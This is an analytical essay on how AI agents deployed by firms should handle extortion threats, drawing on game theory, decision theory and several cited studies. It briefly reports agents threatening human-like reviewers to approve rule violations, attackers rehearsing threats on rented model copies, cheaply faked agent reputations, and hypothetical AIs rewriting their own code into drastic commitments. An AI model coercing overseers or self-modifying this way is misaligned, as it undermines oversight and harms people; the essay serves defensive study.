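The economist Reinhard Selten described the difficulty in *The chain store paradox* (1978). A chain has stores in several towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the payoffs for each town, where a is more than 1 and b is between 0 and 1. The table shows them next to the payoffs in the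 mail-order case, in thousands of dollars, for a threatener that carries out its threats.

| | Chain | Rival | Mail-order firm | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenge, target gives in | 0 | b | −10 | 9 |
| Challenge, target fights | −1 | b − 1 | −100 | −5 |

Selten showed that the chain can't frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few if everyone knows the payoffs and the number of towns.

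1. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market. The rival knows this and opens.
2. In the second-last town, a price war can't change what will happen in the last one, so the chain shares again.
3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every rival opens, and the chain never fights.

By this logic, a mail-order firm that expected exactly 200 threats would pay all 200. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out how strange it is that a rival that had seen the chain fight every earlier rival would still be certain that the chain would share the market next time.

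### How a small doubt deters threats

Both pairs of economists solved the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. Kreps and Wilson assumed a small chance that the chain prefers to fight, while Milgrom and Roberts assumed a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every rival. An agent trained to refuse all threats would follow such a rule.

Suppose the mail-order firm is an ordinary one that would rather pay 10 than lose 100, but threateners think there is one chance in a thousand that it always refuses. Kreps and Wilson's argument then works as follows.

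1. A firm that always refuses never pays. A single payment therefore proves that this firm is ordinary, and from then on Selten's argument applies and it pays everyone.
2. A refusal could come from either kind of firm, so an ordinary firm can hide by refusing.
3. A threatener tries only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is below 64%. If the firm refuses anyway, later threateners find it at least 1.56 times (1/0.64) as likely as before that the firm always refuses.
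4. After 15 such refusals, this probability has risen from 0.1% to at least 75%, and nobody threatens the firm any more.
5. Always refusing therefore costs the firm at most 15 outages, or 1.5 million dollars. Paying 150 threateners would cost the same.

With more than 150 threats left, even an ordinary firm does better by refusing. Threateners who can work this out won't threaten it, so the firm may never have to refuse anyone. In Kreps and Wilson's example, b is 1/2 and deterring one rival earns the firm more than a price war costs it. A one-in-a-thousand doubt that the firm is ordinary then keeps rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain.

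The argument assumes that every threatener sees what happened to the earlier ones, but firms that pay ransoms often keep quiet about it. It also has to explain where the initial doubt comes from. A tough chain that chooses its own plan, as in Adolph and Wolfstetter's model, can't create that doubt if rivals see the plan imperfectly, because the chain would drop the last price war from its plan, then the one before it, and so on. Trained refusal may avoid this problem, because a developer probably couldn't train a model to refuse every threat except the last.

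A threatener can have a reputation too. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single rival that keeps coming back and may itself enjoy a fight. Each side then keeps fighting, hoping the other will give in first, even if both are almost certainly losing money. A ransomware gang that faced the same AI model at one firm after another could end up in the same kind of contest.

### What one copy reveals about the others

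A chain store faces many rivals, while a mail-order firm may receive only one or two serious threats a year. But if a thousand firms run the same model, threateners can learn from what happens at any of them. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is more valuable the more often its owner can use it, and a widely deployed model would use its reputation constantly.

Suppose a threatener thinks a new model is equally likely to be soft, conceding to 90% of threats, or firm, conceding to 1%. Its estimate of p for any copy is about 0.46. If it hears that one copy has conceded, its estimate for all the other copies rises to 0.89. If it hears that one copy has refused, the estimate falls to 0.09, which is low enough to deter even a bluffer in the mail-order case. It would learn much less about managers at other firms from one human manager's decision.

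The more similarly copies behave, the more one copy reveals about the others. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to factual questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.7. N copies with correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so the ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4. Using forty copies hardly raised the number. Training on human preferences, which most developers use, increased the correlation, from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models.

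Deployers can make their agents less alike by giving them different instructions. When Begin and colleagues gave each copy a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Using different models also helped, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.40. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. A firm that changes supplier after its agent pays a threatener may therefore not escape the old model's reputation.

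These studies measured mistakes and trades, not concessions. Other research on copies has used games without threats. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model tended to choose the same action, which helped them in games that reward matching and hurt them in games that reward different choices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling agents how similar they were to each other could make them cooperate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt could make every agent built on the same model fail at once. A well-written threat could be such a prompt.

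The experiments that do involve threats cover one encounter at a time. Oesterheld and colleagues asked models for single decisions, and Smith and colleagues tested pairs of agents. In Smith and colleagues' oversight tasks, an agent asked a reviewer to approve a rule violation and could threaten the reviewer. When reviewers refused after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said the threat had no bearing on their decision 77% of the time. In the scheduling task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of the talks that broke down under coercion. Threateners had no records of how each model had responded before, which could have taught them to expect less from threatening Sonnet. None of these studies tests whether a concession by one copy leads to more threats against the others, or whether refusals lead to fewer.

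### Rehearsing on a copy

In the chain-store game, a rival can find out how the chain responds only by opening a shop. But someone who wants to threaten an AI agent can often rent the same model for a few dollars and test the threat on it first. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. The agent could choose partly at random, so that testing a copy doesn't show exactly what the agent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) analyses this case, where the simulating player learns only the odds of each choice. Those odds are still enough for a threatener to decide whether the threat is worth making.

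Rehearsal can help companies whose agents refuse. Suppose half of all companies use the soft model, half use the firm one, and the threatener can't tell them apart. Threatening a random company earns $1,400 on average, so the threatener will threaten all of them, and nearly every company with the firm model will suffer an outage. If the threatener can find out which model each company uses and rehearse on it, it will threaten only those with the soft model and earn $7,600 from each. Companies with the firm model then deter threats without suffering any real attacks.

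An agent also can't easily respond one way to simulated threats and another way to real ones. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that someone can run many copies of an AI and erase its memory, and that in a good enough simulation the AI can't tell that the situation isn't real. An agent that wants to concede to real threats will therefore sometimes concede in a simulation, and the threatener will notice.

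But rehearsal also lets a threatener search cheaply for a message that works, since a private attempt on a rented model might cost a few cents. The main obstacle is that the threatener doesn't have the deployer's instructions and tools, so its copy may behave differently from the real agent. Deployers can make rehearsal less reliable by keeping their instructions secret, but a secret instruction to refuse all threats won't deter a threatener whose copy concedes.

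### When a reputation resets

News of a successful threat can spread among threateners much faster than developers can respond. If a message makes one copy pay, its author can send it to copies at a thousand other firms within the hour. Kidnappers also respond to successes, though probably more slowly. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimates that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries.

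What threateners have learned about a model may no longer apply once a new version is released. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a chain that gives in once can never recover its reputation, but a developer whose model has paid can retrain it and release a new version. However, a new version may also lose a good reputation. Kreps and Wilson show that if the chain discounts the future heavily enough, it gives in to the first rival. With the mail-order payoffs, this happens if the firm values each later round at less than 90% of the round before.

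A 10% chance that an agent's reputation resets between one threat and the next has much the same effect as discounting future benefits by 10% per threat. Suppose a developer releases a new version every three months, and each release resets the reputation. If copies of each version receive 500 threats in total, the reset barely matters to the deployers as a group. But a firm that uses its own customised agent and receives two threats per version would usually lose its reputation before the benefits of refusing made up for the harm.

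Threateners also need to know which model they are dealing with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that unique identifiers for agents would make reputation systems possible, but warns that an agent could also use such a system to build a reputation for carrying out threats. An identifier may also stay the same when the model behind it changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists "model swapping", in which an agent runs an altered model, as an attack that identity schemes must withstand.

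Agent registries built on ERC-8004, a proposed standard, have been running on Ethereum since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). They register agents' identities, collect feedback on the agents and let them request independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most of the registered identities were placeholders, and that one feedback record was enough to fabricate a reputation, which cost $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on two other blockchains. At these prices, an agent that concedes to threats could buy a record of refusing them, and an agent that bluffs could buy a record of carrying out its threats.

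Agents can also abandon a bad reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat once, drop its identity and start again under another. Its reputation keeps it honest only if it would lose more by having to rebuild that reputation than it would gain by cheating. An agent that had paid a ransom could likewise return under a new name, and so could a threatener that had failed to follow through. The problem is worse when one party has many names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals. A hundred agents that all refuse threats could therefore belong to one person.

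### Nine demands or nine thousand

Even if threateners judge every copy by what one copy does, the firm that receives a threat may have little reason to protect the others. In Selten's game, one chain owns all the stores, so it gains whenever a rival stays away from any of them. A thousand firms running the same model are more like the separate owners of a thousand shops under one brand.

Suppose an attack is certain to follow a refusal. In the mail-order case, refusing then costs 100 thousand dollars and paying costs 10, a difference of 90. If paying attracts n more demands of 10 thousand each, refusing attracts none, and the agent's principal has to meet a share s of the later demands, then refusing is cheaper for that principal when

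10sn > 90, which is the same as n > 9/s.

If one party receives all the later demands, s is 1, and refusing is worthwhile if paying would attract more than 9 of them. If a deployer receives one in a thousand of the later demands, refusing is worthwhile only if paying would attract more than 9,000. If only half of refused threats lead to an attack, refusing costs 50 thousand on average, and these thresholds fall to 4 and 4,000.

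Suppose an attack is certain to follow a refusal, and one payment would attract 500 more demands across the thousand firms. Each firm would then receive half an extra demand on average, so paying costs the threatened firm 10 thousand now and an expected 5 thousand later, compared with 100 thousand for refusing. It pays and saves 85 thousand, but the other 999 firms lose about 5 million between them. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because every firm benefits when the others refuse but would rather not bear the cost itself.

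Once a few firms have paid, the others have even less reason to refuse than the first firm had. Threateners already know that copies of the model pay, so one more payment attracts few new demands, and one firm's refusal won't restore the model's reputation.

Threateners would reduce the free-rider problem if they could rehearse on an exact copy of each firm's agent, including its instructions. They would judge each firm by its own agent, so a firm that refused to concede would keep the whole benefit. The problem is worst when threateners know which model a firm uses but not how the firm has instructed it.

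### Who could get every deployer to refuse

The developer is best placed to act, because it can train refusal into every copy at once. But its customers face the later demands, so the developer loses money only if they leave or pay less for the model. Each customer would also like everyone else's agent to refuse while its own can still pay. A developer that offered a setting to turn refusal off might therefore win customers from one that didn't, and if enough of them used it, the model would lose its reputation for refusing. Developers may also free-ride on each other. If threateners treat all leading models alike, much of the benefit of one developer's training goes to its competitors' customers.

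An insurer could bear a larger share of the cost of later demands than a single firm does. If it covered a tenth of the firms, it would gain from a refusal whenever paying would attract more than 90 new demands. It could cover outages but not ransoms, on condition that its customers' agents refuse to pay. The firms could also set up their own fund to compensate a threatened firm for the $90,000 that refusing costs it. With a thousand firms, each would contribute only $90, whereas the 500 demands in the example would cost each firm $5,000 on average.

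But insurance can also make refusal less likely. A firm whose policy covers ransoms but not outages pays nothing if it gives in and 100 thousand if it refuses. Clendenin argues in *"No Concessions" With No Teeth* (2007) that kidnap insurers and their customers undermine the United States' policy against concessions to hostage takers. An insurer may also prefer to settle if most later demands will target firms it doesn't cover.

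A regulator can require every firm in its country to refuse threats, including firms that would rather free-ride on others' refusals. It could do this by banning ransom payments, for example. It could also require developers to train their models to refuse and forbid them to sell a way to turn off that training's effect. But the same models run in many countries. If threateners judge a model by what its copies do anywhere, a payment in a country without such rules will attract threats against firms in a country that has them.

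## Whether updateless reasoning makes external binding unnecessary

So far, someone else has always made the agent refuse, such as a bank that enforces a limit, a developer that trains the model or a regulator that forbids payment. Some decision theorists believe an agent that reasons well enough wouldn't need anyone else to bind it, because it would work out that refusing is the better policy, and threateners who knew this would leave it alone. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write that agents who follow their theory resist extortion and have "no need for ratification procedures or binding precommitments", because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

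### Mechanical Blackmail

The main example of extortion comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that would publish it, which would cost each of them $1 million. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. It stops only if the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions are always right. When the program starts, it sends the agent a letter.

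Suppose the agent has just received the letter. What it does depends on its decision theory.

- Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects. The program is already running, so paying will cost $1,000 and refusing will cost $1 million. The agent pays.
- Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Given that the letter has arrived, learning that it had paid would mean a loss of $1,000, and learning that it had refused would mean a loss of $1 million. The agent pays.
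- Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. If the procedure's output is "pay", the blackmailer will have predicted this and started the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she will have predicted that and left the agent alone. The agent refuses.

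The blackmailer can foresee all of this, so she threatens agents that follow CDT or EDT but not those that follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, before she makes her prediction, a CDT or EDT agent would pay to bind itself to refuse.

But a CDT agent doesn't always take the chance to bind itself. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the blackmailer makes her prediction from the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains that a CDT agent won't do so, because rewriting itself now can't change a prediction based on its original code. An AI agent would be in this position if a threatener had already copied its weights, and someone else would have needed to bind it before the copy was made.

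The XOR Blackmail case shows another weakness of EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is a sure sign that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. The letter isn't a threat, since the predictor won't harm the house either way. An EDT agent could therefore lose money to anyone who sends it carefully selected news.

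### How accurate the prediction must be

Real threateners make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent that refuses then loses $900 on average, and one that pays loses $1,000, so an FDT agent still refuses. It does so even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that it is about to lose $1 million. If she made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, it would pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

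Now suppose that she is equally likely to misjudge payers and refusers, and is right with probability a. An agent whose policy is to pay receives a threat with probability a and loses aD on average. An agent whose policy is to refuse receives one only when she is wrong, and loses (1 − a)H. Refusing is the better policy when

(1 − a)H < aD, which is the same as a > H/(H + D).

In general, refusing is better only if a paying agent is more than H/D times as likely to receive a threat as a refusing one, where H is the threatened harm and D is the amount demanded. That ratio is 1,000 in Mechanical Blackmail, so the blackmailer has to predict the agent's response correctly more than 99.9% of the time (1,000,000/1,001,000). In the mail-order case, the ratio is 10 and the required accuracy is about 91% (100/110).

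FDT therefore allows paying in some cases. If a threatener picks its targets at random and nothing the agent does will influence later threats, an FDT agent pays as any other agent would.

### The argument against binding

The claim that a good reasoner doesn't need binding depends on three premises.

1. The agent follows the policy that looked best before any threat arrived.
2. Threateners decide whether to threaten in response to the target's policy.
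3. Threateners can predict that policy accurately enough.

If all three are true, the agent refuses, threateners expect it to, and it hardly ever receives a threat. The firm then doesn't need to split its agent into a negotiator and a payer. A smart agent that holds the payment credentials can make the same decisions that a negotiator without them would have made. It can also do things the negotiator can't, such as paying an honest supplier's unexpected bill.

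Updateless reasoning might solve the free-rider problem among firms that use the same model. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two identical reasoners in separate rooms. Each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000. An FDT agent cooperates because it expects its twin to reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning. A thousand copies of an FDT agent could refuse threats for the same reason, without a regulator to make them. However, the copies would all have to reason alike even though they work for different firms under different instructions.

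### Refusing a threat that has already arrived

Many philosophers reject the first premise. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) gives the example of someone whose indiscretion would ruin them if it came out, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Someone who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed, but this victim already has been and can no longer choose to avoid it.

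Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that we should judge a decision theory by how well its followers do on average, counting the threats they never receive. Schwarz acknowledges that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that FDT addresses a different question from CDT and EDT. If FDT is a theory of which commitments to have, both sides could be right.

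A thought experiment called Bomb makes refusal look even worse. An agent can go right, which costs $100, or left, which is free. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put a bomb on the left if it predicted that the agent would go right. The predictor has also written the agent a note saying that it made this prediction and that the bomb is there. An FDT agent goes left despite the note, and the bomb kills it.

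The bomb case becomes a ransomware attack if the predictor loses something when the agent goes left. An extortionist predicts whether a company will pay $100 to recover its files. If it expects the company to pay, it encrypts the files and leaves a note. If it expects a refusal, it doesn't attack, because a failed attack wastes its effort and may attract the police. Paying corresponds to going right, and refusing corresponds to going left. A company that always refuses, and is attacked because of a rare wrong prediction, is in the same position as the agent that meets the bomb, but its policy no longer looks absurd.

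The policy is more sensible the rarer the extortionist's mistakes are. If the extortionist were wrong once in a trillion trillion attempts, the mail-order firm would lose almost nothing by refusing. If it were right 90% of the time, the firm would lose $10,000 on average by refusing and only $9,000 by paying.

Someone building an agent can choose its dispositions beforehand, so they don't have to settle what is rational once a threat has arrived. Schwarz agrees that an engineer should take into account the threats an agent avoids, but would get the same result by changing what the agent cares about. Suppose a man with something to hide is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than pay. His pride works like a penalty for conceding, so CDT tells him to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows him will choose another victim. An agent doesn't give itself this pride, so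 this is another case of trained refusal, in which the developer does the binding.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also doubts that FDT-like theories have an advantage that CDT agents can't get by committing in advance. A defender of FDT could reply that a CDT agent has to foresee each threat, whereas an FDT agent can work out its response when the threat arrives. DiGiovanni's answer to a similar argument about cooperation also applies to threats. An agent that adopted such a theory beforehand had already committed itself. If it adopts the theory only now, the defender has to show why its new reasoning should be connected to what the other side decided earlier. Suppose the mail-order firm's agent paid an extortionist last month and became convinced of FDT yesterday. If the next extortionist chose the firm because of last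 month's payment, the agent's new policy came too late to prevent that threat.

It is also unclear how to compute what FDT recommends. The agent has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition of this kind, and that there is no good model of any other way to reason from one. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this problem open.

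A more pragmatic version of FDT avoids these impossible suppositions. The agent looks for good evidence that something else in the world, such as an exact copy or a faithful simulation of it, is computing the same decision. It weighs each possible match by its likelihood and otherwise follows CDT. A developer could probably build such an agent. But most extortionists don't run a faithful simulation of their target, and an agent that found no convincing match would fall back on CDT and pay.

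### Threateners that ignore the target's policy

The second premise, that threateners respond to the target's policy, may be the weakest. The agent refuses unconditionally so that the threatener has to adapt, but the threatener can threaten unconditionally for the same reason. DiGiovanni argues that in bargaining generally, an agent that doesn't let its policy depend on the other side's, for fear of exploitation, can't be confident that the other side will adapt its policy to the agent's.

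Suppose the mail-order firm can either refuse everyone or yield only to threateners that would threaten it regardless of its policy. The results, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| | Threatener threatens only if it expects payment | Threatener threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm refuses everyone | Firm 0, threatener 0 | Firm −100, threatener −5 |
| Firm yields to threateners that would threaten regardless | Firm 0, threatener 0 | Firm −10, threatener 9 |

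Whatever the threatener does, refusing everyone never leaves the firm better off than yielding, and it may leave the firm much worse off. The only reason to refuse everyone is that it may discourage threateners from threatening regardless. By the same arithmetic as before, it is worthwhile only if it makes the firm less than a tenth as likely to meet such a threatener. A threatener gains by threatening regardless if it thinks that more than 36% of firms would yield. If both sides are stubborn, the firm loses far more than the threatener, so being wrong about the other side does the threatener less harm.

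Targets can help themselves by refusing together, since a threatener that expects every target to refuse has no reason to be stubborn. DiGiovanni expects extreme demands to be uncommon because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an extreme one, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But AIs could have very different values from ours, and some may consider a conflict worth risking.

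Critics often use the example of a boulder to dispute the answer that defenders of updateless reasoning give to stubborn threateners. A boulder rolling towards a car won't change course because of the driver's policy, so any sensible driver swerves. If an extortionist can make itself as unresponsive as a boulder, it seems that the agent should give way to it too.

The defenders reply that the right response depends on why the boulder is rolling. An ordinary boulder would be there even if drivers never swerved. But if an extortionist made itself unresponsive because it expected some agents to give in, the agent should refuse, even if the extortionist never thought about this agent in particular. Suppose a script will take the mail-order firm's website offline on Friday unless the firm pays $10,000, and the site's security certificate will expire the same day, with the same effect, unless the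 firm pays to renew it. Neither the script nor the certificate will respond to the firm's policy. The firm should renew the certificate, which would expire whether or not firms paid for renewals, but refuse to pay the extortionist, who set up the script only because some firms pay.

An agent can apply this test only if it knows how the danger arose, which extortionists have a strong incentive to hide. A charging animal is probably acting on its own, but someone may have trained it to charge at people who carry food. The test is also informal, and even its defenders acknowledge that they can't yet derive it from first principles, so developers have no algorithm to implement.

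Even if the agent judges correctly, the script will still take the website offline. Refusing helps only if extortionists foresee it before they automate their attacks. Some defenders would therefore have the agent pay occasionally, but too rarely for the extortionist to profit.

### Races to commit first

If committing first gives an advantage, both sides will want to commit early. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to any commitment they learn about in time.

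In such a race, what each agent knows when it commits matters, not the clock time. Suppose an agent thinks carefully about its opponent and concludes that the opponent will never back down. It then has a reason to back down itself, and might have done better by committing before it thought about the opponent. Agents therefore have an incentive to make their most important commitments when they know least.

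In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for dividing a gain, and they can give different answers. When the AIs meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they end up in all-out war. So even if two agents bind themselves only to resist threats, each may treat the other's resistance as a threat.

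Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early may lead even intelligent AIs to make such stupid commitments before they are wise enough to know better. AIs can also make drastic commitments more easily than people can, by altering their own code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

Updateless reasoning should reduce the pressure to commit early, because an agent can ask later what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent commitments that overlook something obvious, such as another fair way to divide the gain. But if two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are still playing Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The more confident each agent is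 that the other will give in, the more reason it has to hold to its own demand.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid the problem, since an agent could resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until after committing. The author later found a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the proposed method might prevent disaster when both sides have already raced to commit and their demands overlap slightly.

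### Which beliefs count as earlier ones

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its earlier beliefs, so its choice is only as good as those beliefs. Suppose the mail-order firm's agent started out believing that 5% of potential threateners would threaten anyone and that the rest would threaten only firms that pay. It would expect to lose 5 thousand dollars per potential threatener by refusing and 10 thousand by paying, so it would refuse. If it had started out believing that 20% would threaten anyone, it would expect to lose 20 thousand by refusing, so it would pay. Two agents can therefore apply updateless reasoning correctly but respond to the same email in opposite ways because they started with different beliefs.

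An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and then react as its earlier self would have wanted, so critics who sometimes describe it as afraid to learn are not quite fair. For example, it could plan to refuse at first but start paying after ten threats, since ten threats would suggest that its refusals don't deter anyone. But a threatener that knew about this plan could send ten threats. Whenever the agent lets information change what it does, it may respond better to the facts, but others may be able to exploit the change. Which risk is greater depends on what the agent already believes about the others, so agents with different beliefs will let different information affect their actions.

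It is also hard to say which of the agent's beliefs count as earlier ones. An agent that keeps most of what it now knows, including that stubborn extortionists are common, may conclude that paying is the best policy, while one that sets aside too much may commit itself to something foolish. A language model learns a great deal about extortion in training, so it has no obvious point of view from before it knew about threats.

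### A good reasoner may still want a lock

The third premise is that threateners can predict the agent's policy. Perfect reasoning helps an agent only if threateners know that the agent reasons this way. DiGiovanni thinks it is a big assumption that an agent could convince others that it is updateless.

An FDT agent is in one way harder to predict than an agent with a simple rule, because its actions depend on its beliefs. In Mechanical Blackmail, it refuses to pay if it thinks the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, and pays if it thinks the rate is 0.11%. To predict what the agent will do, the blackmailer therefore has to know how accurate it thinks she is. If the agent's money is in a wallet that can pay only ten suppliers, she doesn't need to know its beliefs to predict that it won't pay her.

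Suppose threateners correctly predict whether an unbound agent would pay 80% of the time. On the mail-order figures, refusing would cost the firm 20 thousand dollars on average and paying would cost 8 thousand, so even an FDT agent would pay. If a public lock on the agent's money raised the threateners' accuracy to 99%, refusing would cost 1 thousand on average. The agent should therefore accept the lock if it costs the firm less than 7 thousand dollars per potential threatener.

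FDT recommends external binding whenever the binding makes the agent sufficiently easier to predict. The agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's example doesn't need it because the blackmailer already predicts the agent almost perfectly.

More intelligence doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to predict. An agent that could tell a simulated threat from a real one would do best to refuse in the simulation and pay in reality, so a threatener that isn't sure how good its simulation is can't fully trust a simulated refusal. A lock on the agent's money avoids this problem because the agent can't release the money even if it wants to.

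### Whether today's models reason this way

A language model's approach to threats comes from its training, since developers don't build models around a decision theory. DiGiovanni sees no clear reason why training should favour theories like FDT. Some reinforcement learning algorithms favour CDT-like behaviour in problems that involve predictors.

Suppose a developer trains the mail-order firm's agent on simulated threats from a threatener that can predict it. In episodes where the threatener makes no threat, the agent never decides whether to pay, so training has no refusal to reward. In episodes with a threat, paying scores better than refusing, so training makes paying more likely. The threatener predicts this and threatens more often. Eventually the agent is threatened in every episode and always pays, although it would have done better by always refusing. The developer could avoid this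 by training several versions of the agent and keeping the one that lost least over all its episodes, including those without threats.

The older models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested didn't consistently follow CDT, EDT or FDT. Some gave in to pointless threats, which all three theories recommend ignoring. Today's models are far more capable and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a model could avoid them and still give in whenever an attack would do more harm than meeting the demand.

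Asking a model for its views on decision theory wouldn't show whether it would give in to a threat. It may have learned the arguments for FDT from online discussions and still pay a threatener when it is working through a firm's invoices. In the repeated games that Shi and colleagues studied, models often announced one move and made another.

A test could give the model two versions of a one-off threat that nobody else will ever hear about, where an attack is certain to follow a refusal. In one version, the threatener chose its target by predicting almost perfectly who would pay, and in the other it chose at random. A model that reasons like a CDT agent will pay both times, and one that follows a fixed refusal policy will refuse both times. Only a model that reasons like an FDT agent will refuse the accurate predictor and pay the random one. The test depends on the model knowing how the threatener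 chose its target, which an agent can't reliably learn from a real extortion email.

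## What rigid refusal loses when the threatener is not deterred

If the mail-order firm's agent never pays, the firm loses nothing as long as threateners stay away. But if one attacks anyway, the firm loses $100,000 when it could have paid $10,000. Whether refusal is worthwhile therefore depends on how many threateners it fails to deter and whether paying them would have prevented the harm.

Governments face the same choice with hostage takers. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), their result holds only if terrorists believe the pledge, everyone has the relevant information, terrorists gain only from a successful negotiation, and the government spends enough on security to make hostage-taking fail. The survey treats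 all four conditions as doubtful in practice.

### Who threatens anyway

Some threateners want the harm itself. Suppose a competitor would gain $7,000 in sales from the mail-order firm's outage. After spending $1,000 on the threat and $4,000 on the attack, it would still be $2,000 ahead, so knowing that the firm is certain to refuse won't stop it. By Schelling's test, its message is closer to a warning, since the competitor would be glad to attack. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, similarly explains that terrorists may take hostages whom nobody will ransom because they want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to murder the hostages and blame an obstinate government.

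Other threateners commit themselves before they learn the target's policy. An extortionist might write a script in March that will attack thousands of firms in December unless they pay. If one of those firms announces in June that it never pays, the announcement comes too late. It might have helped in February, but an extortionist with that many targets cares about how many of them will pay. To deter the attack, many firms would have to announce that they never pay before the script is written.

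Publicizing a refusal policy works best on threateners who don't know about it. Jenkins counts 356 Americans kidnapped by terrorists or other groups between 1970 and 2016. In 18 of these cases, the kidnappers were remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally impaired, who probably didn't understand that the United States refuses to make concessions.

Disbelief in a no-concessions policy is harder to correct. According to War on the Rocks, President Reagan declared in 1985 that America would never make concessions to terrorists. In the same decade, his administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to get American hostages in Lebanon released. Jenkins notes that some hostages went free while kidnappers took more. Some terrorists also suspect that rescues and escapes are cover stories for secret deals. Repeating the policy won't persuade them, but a long record of refusals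 or a binding they can check for themselves might.

Publicizing a policy of refusal works least well against automated threats, because their senders, like other mass mailers, have little reason to check whether a firm has one. If software can write and send a tailored threat for one cent and demand $10,000, a bluffer profits as long as more than one target in a million pays.

### How many undeterred threats are too many

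Suppose a firm that pays would receive Ns threats from threateners who can be deterred and Nu from those who can't. If the firm refuses instead, a share q of the deterrable threats never arrives. Assume for now that paying always averts the harm and that an attack follows every refusal. Then

paying costs (Ns + Nu)D, and refusing costs (Nu + (1 − q)Ns)H.

With D = 10, H = 100 and Ns = 20, the costs in thousands of dollars are as follows.

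| Undeterred threats (Nu) | Share of the others deterred (q) | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 210 | 100 |
| 3 | 100% | 230 | 300 |
| 0 | 90% | 200 | 200 |

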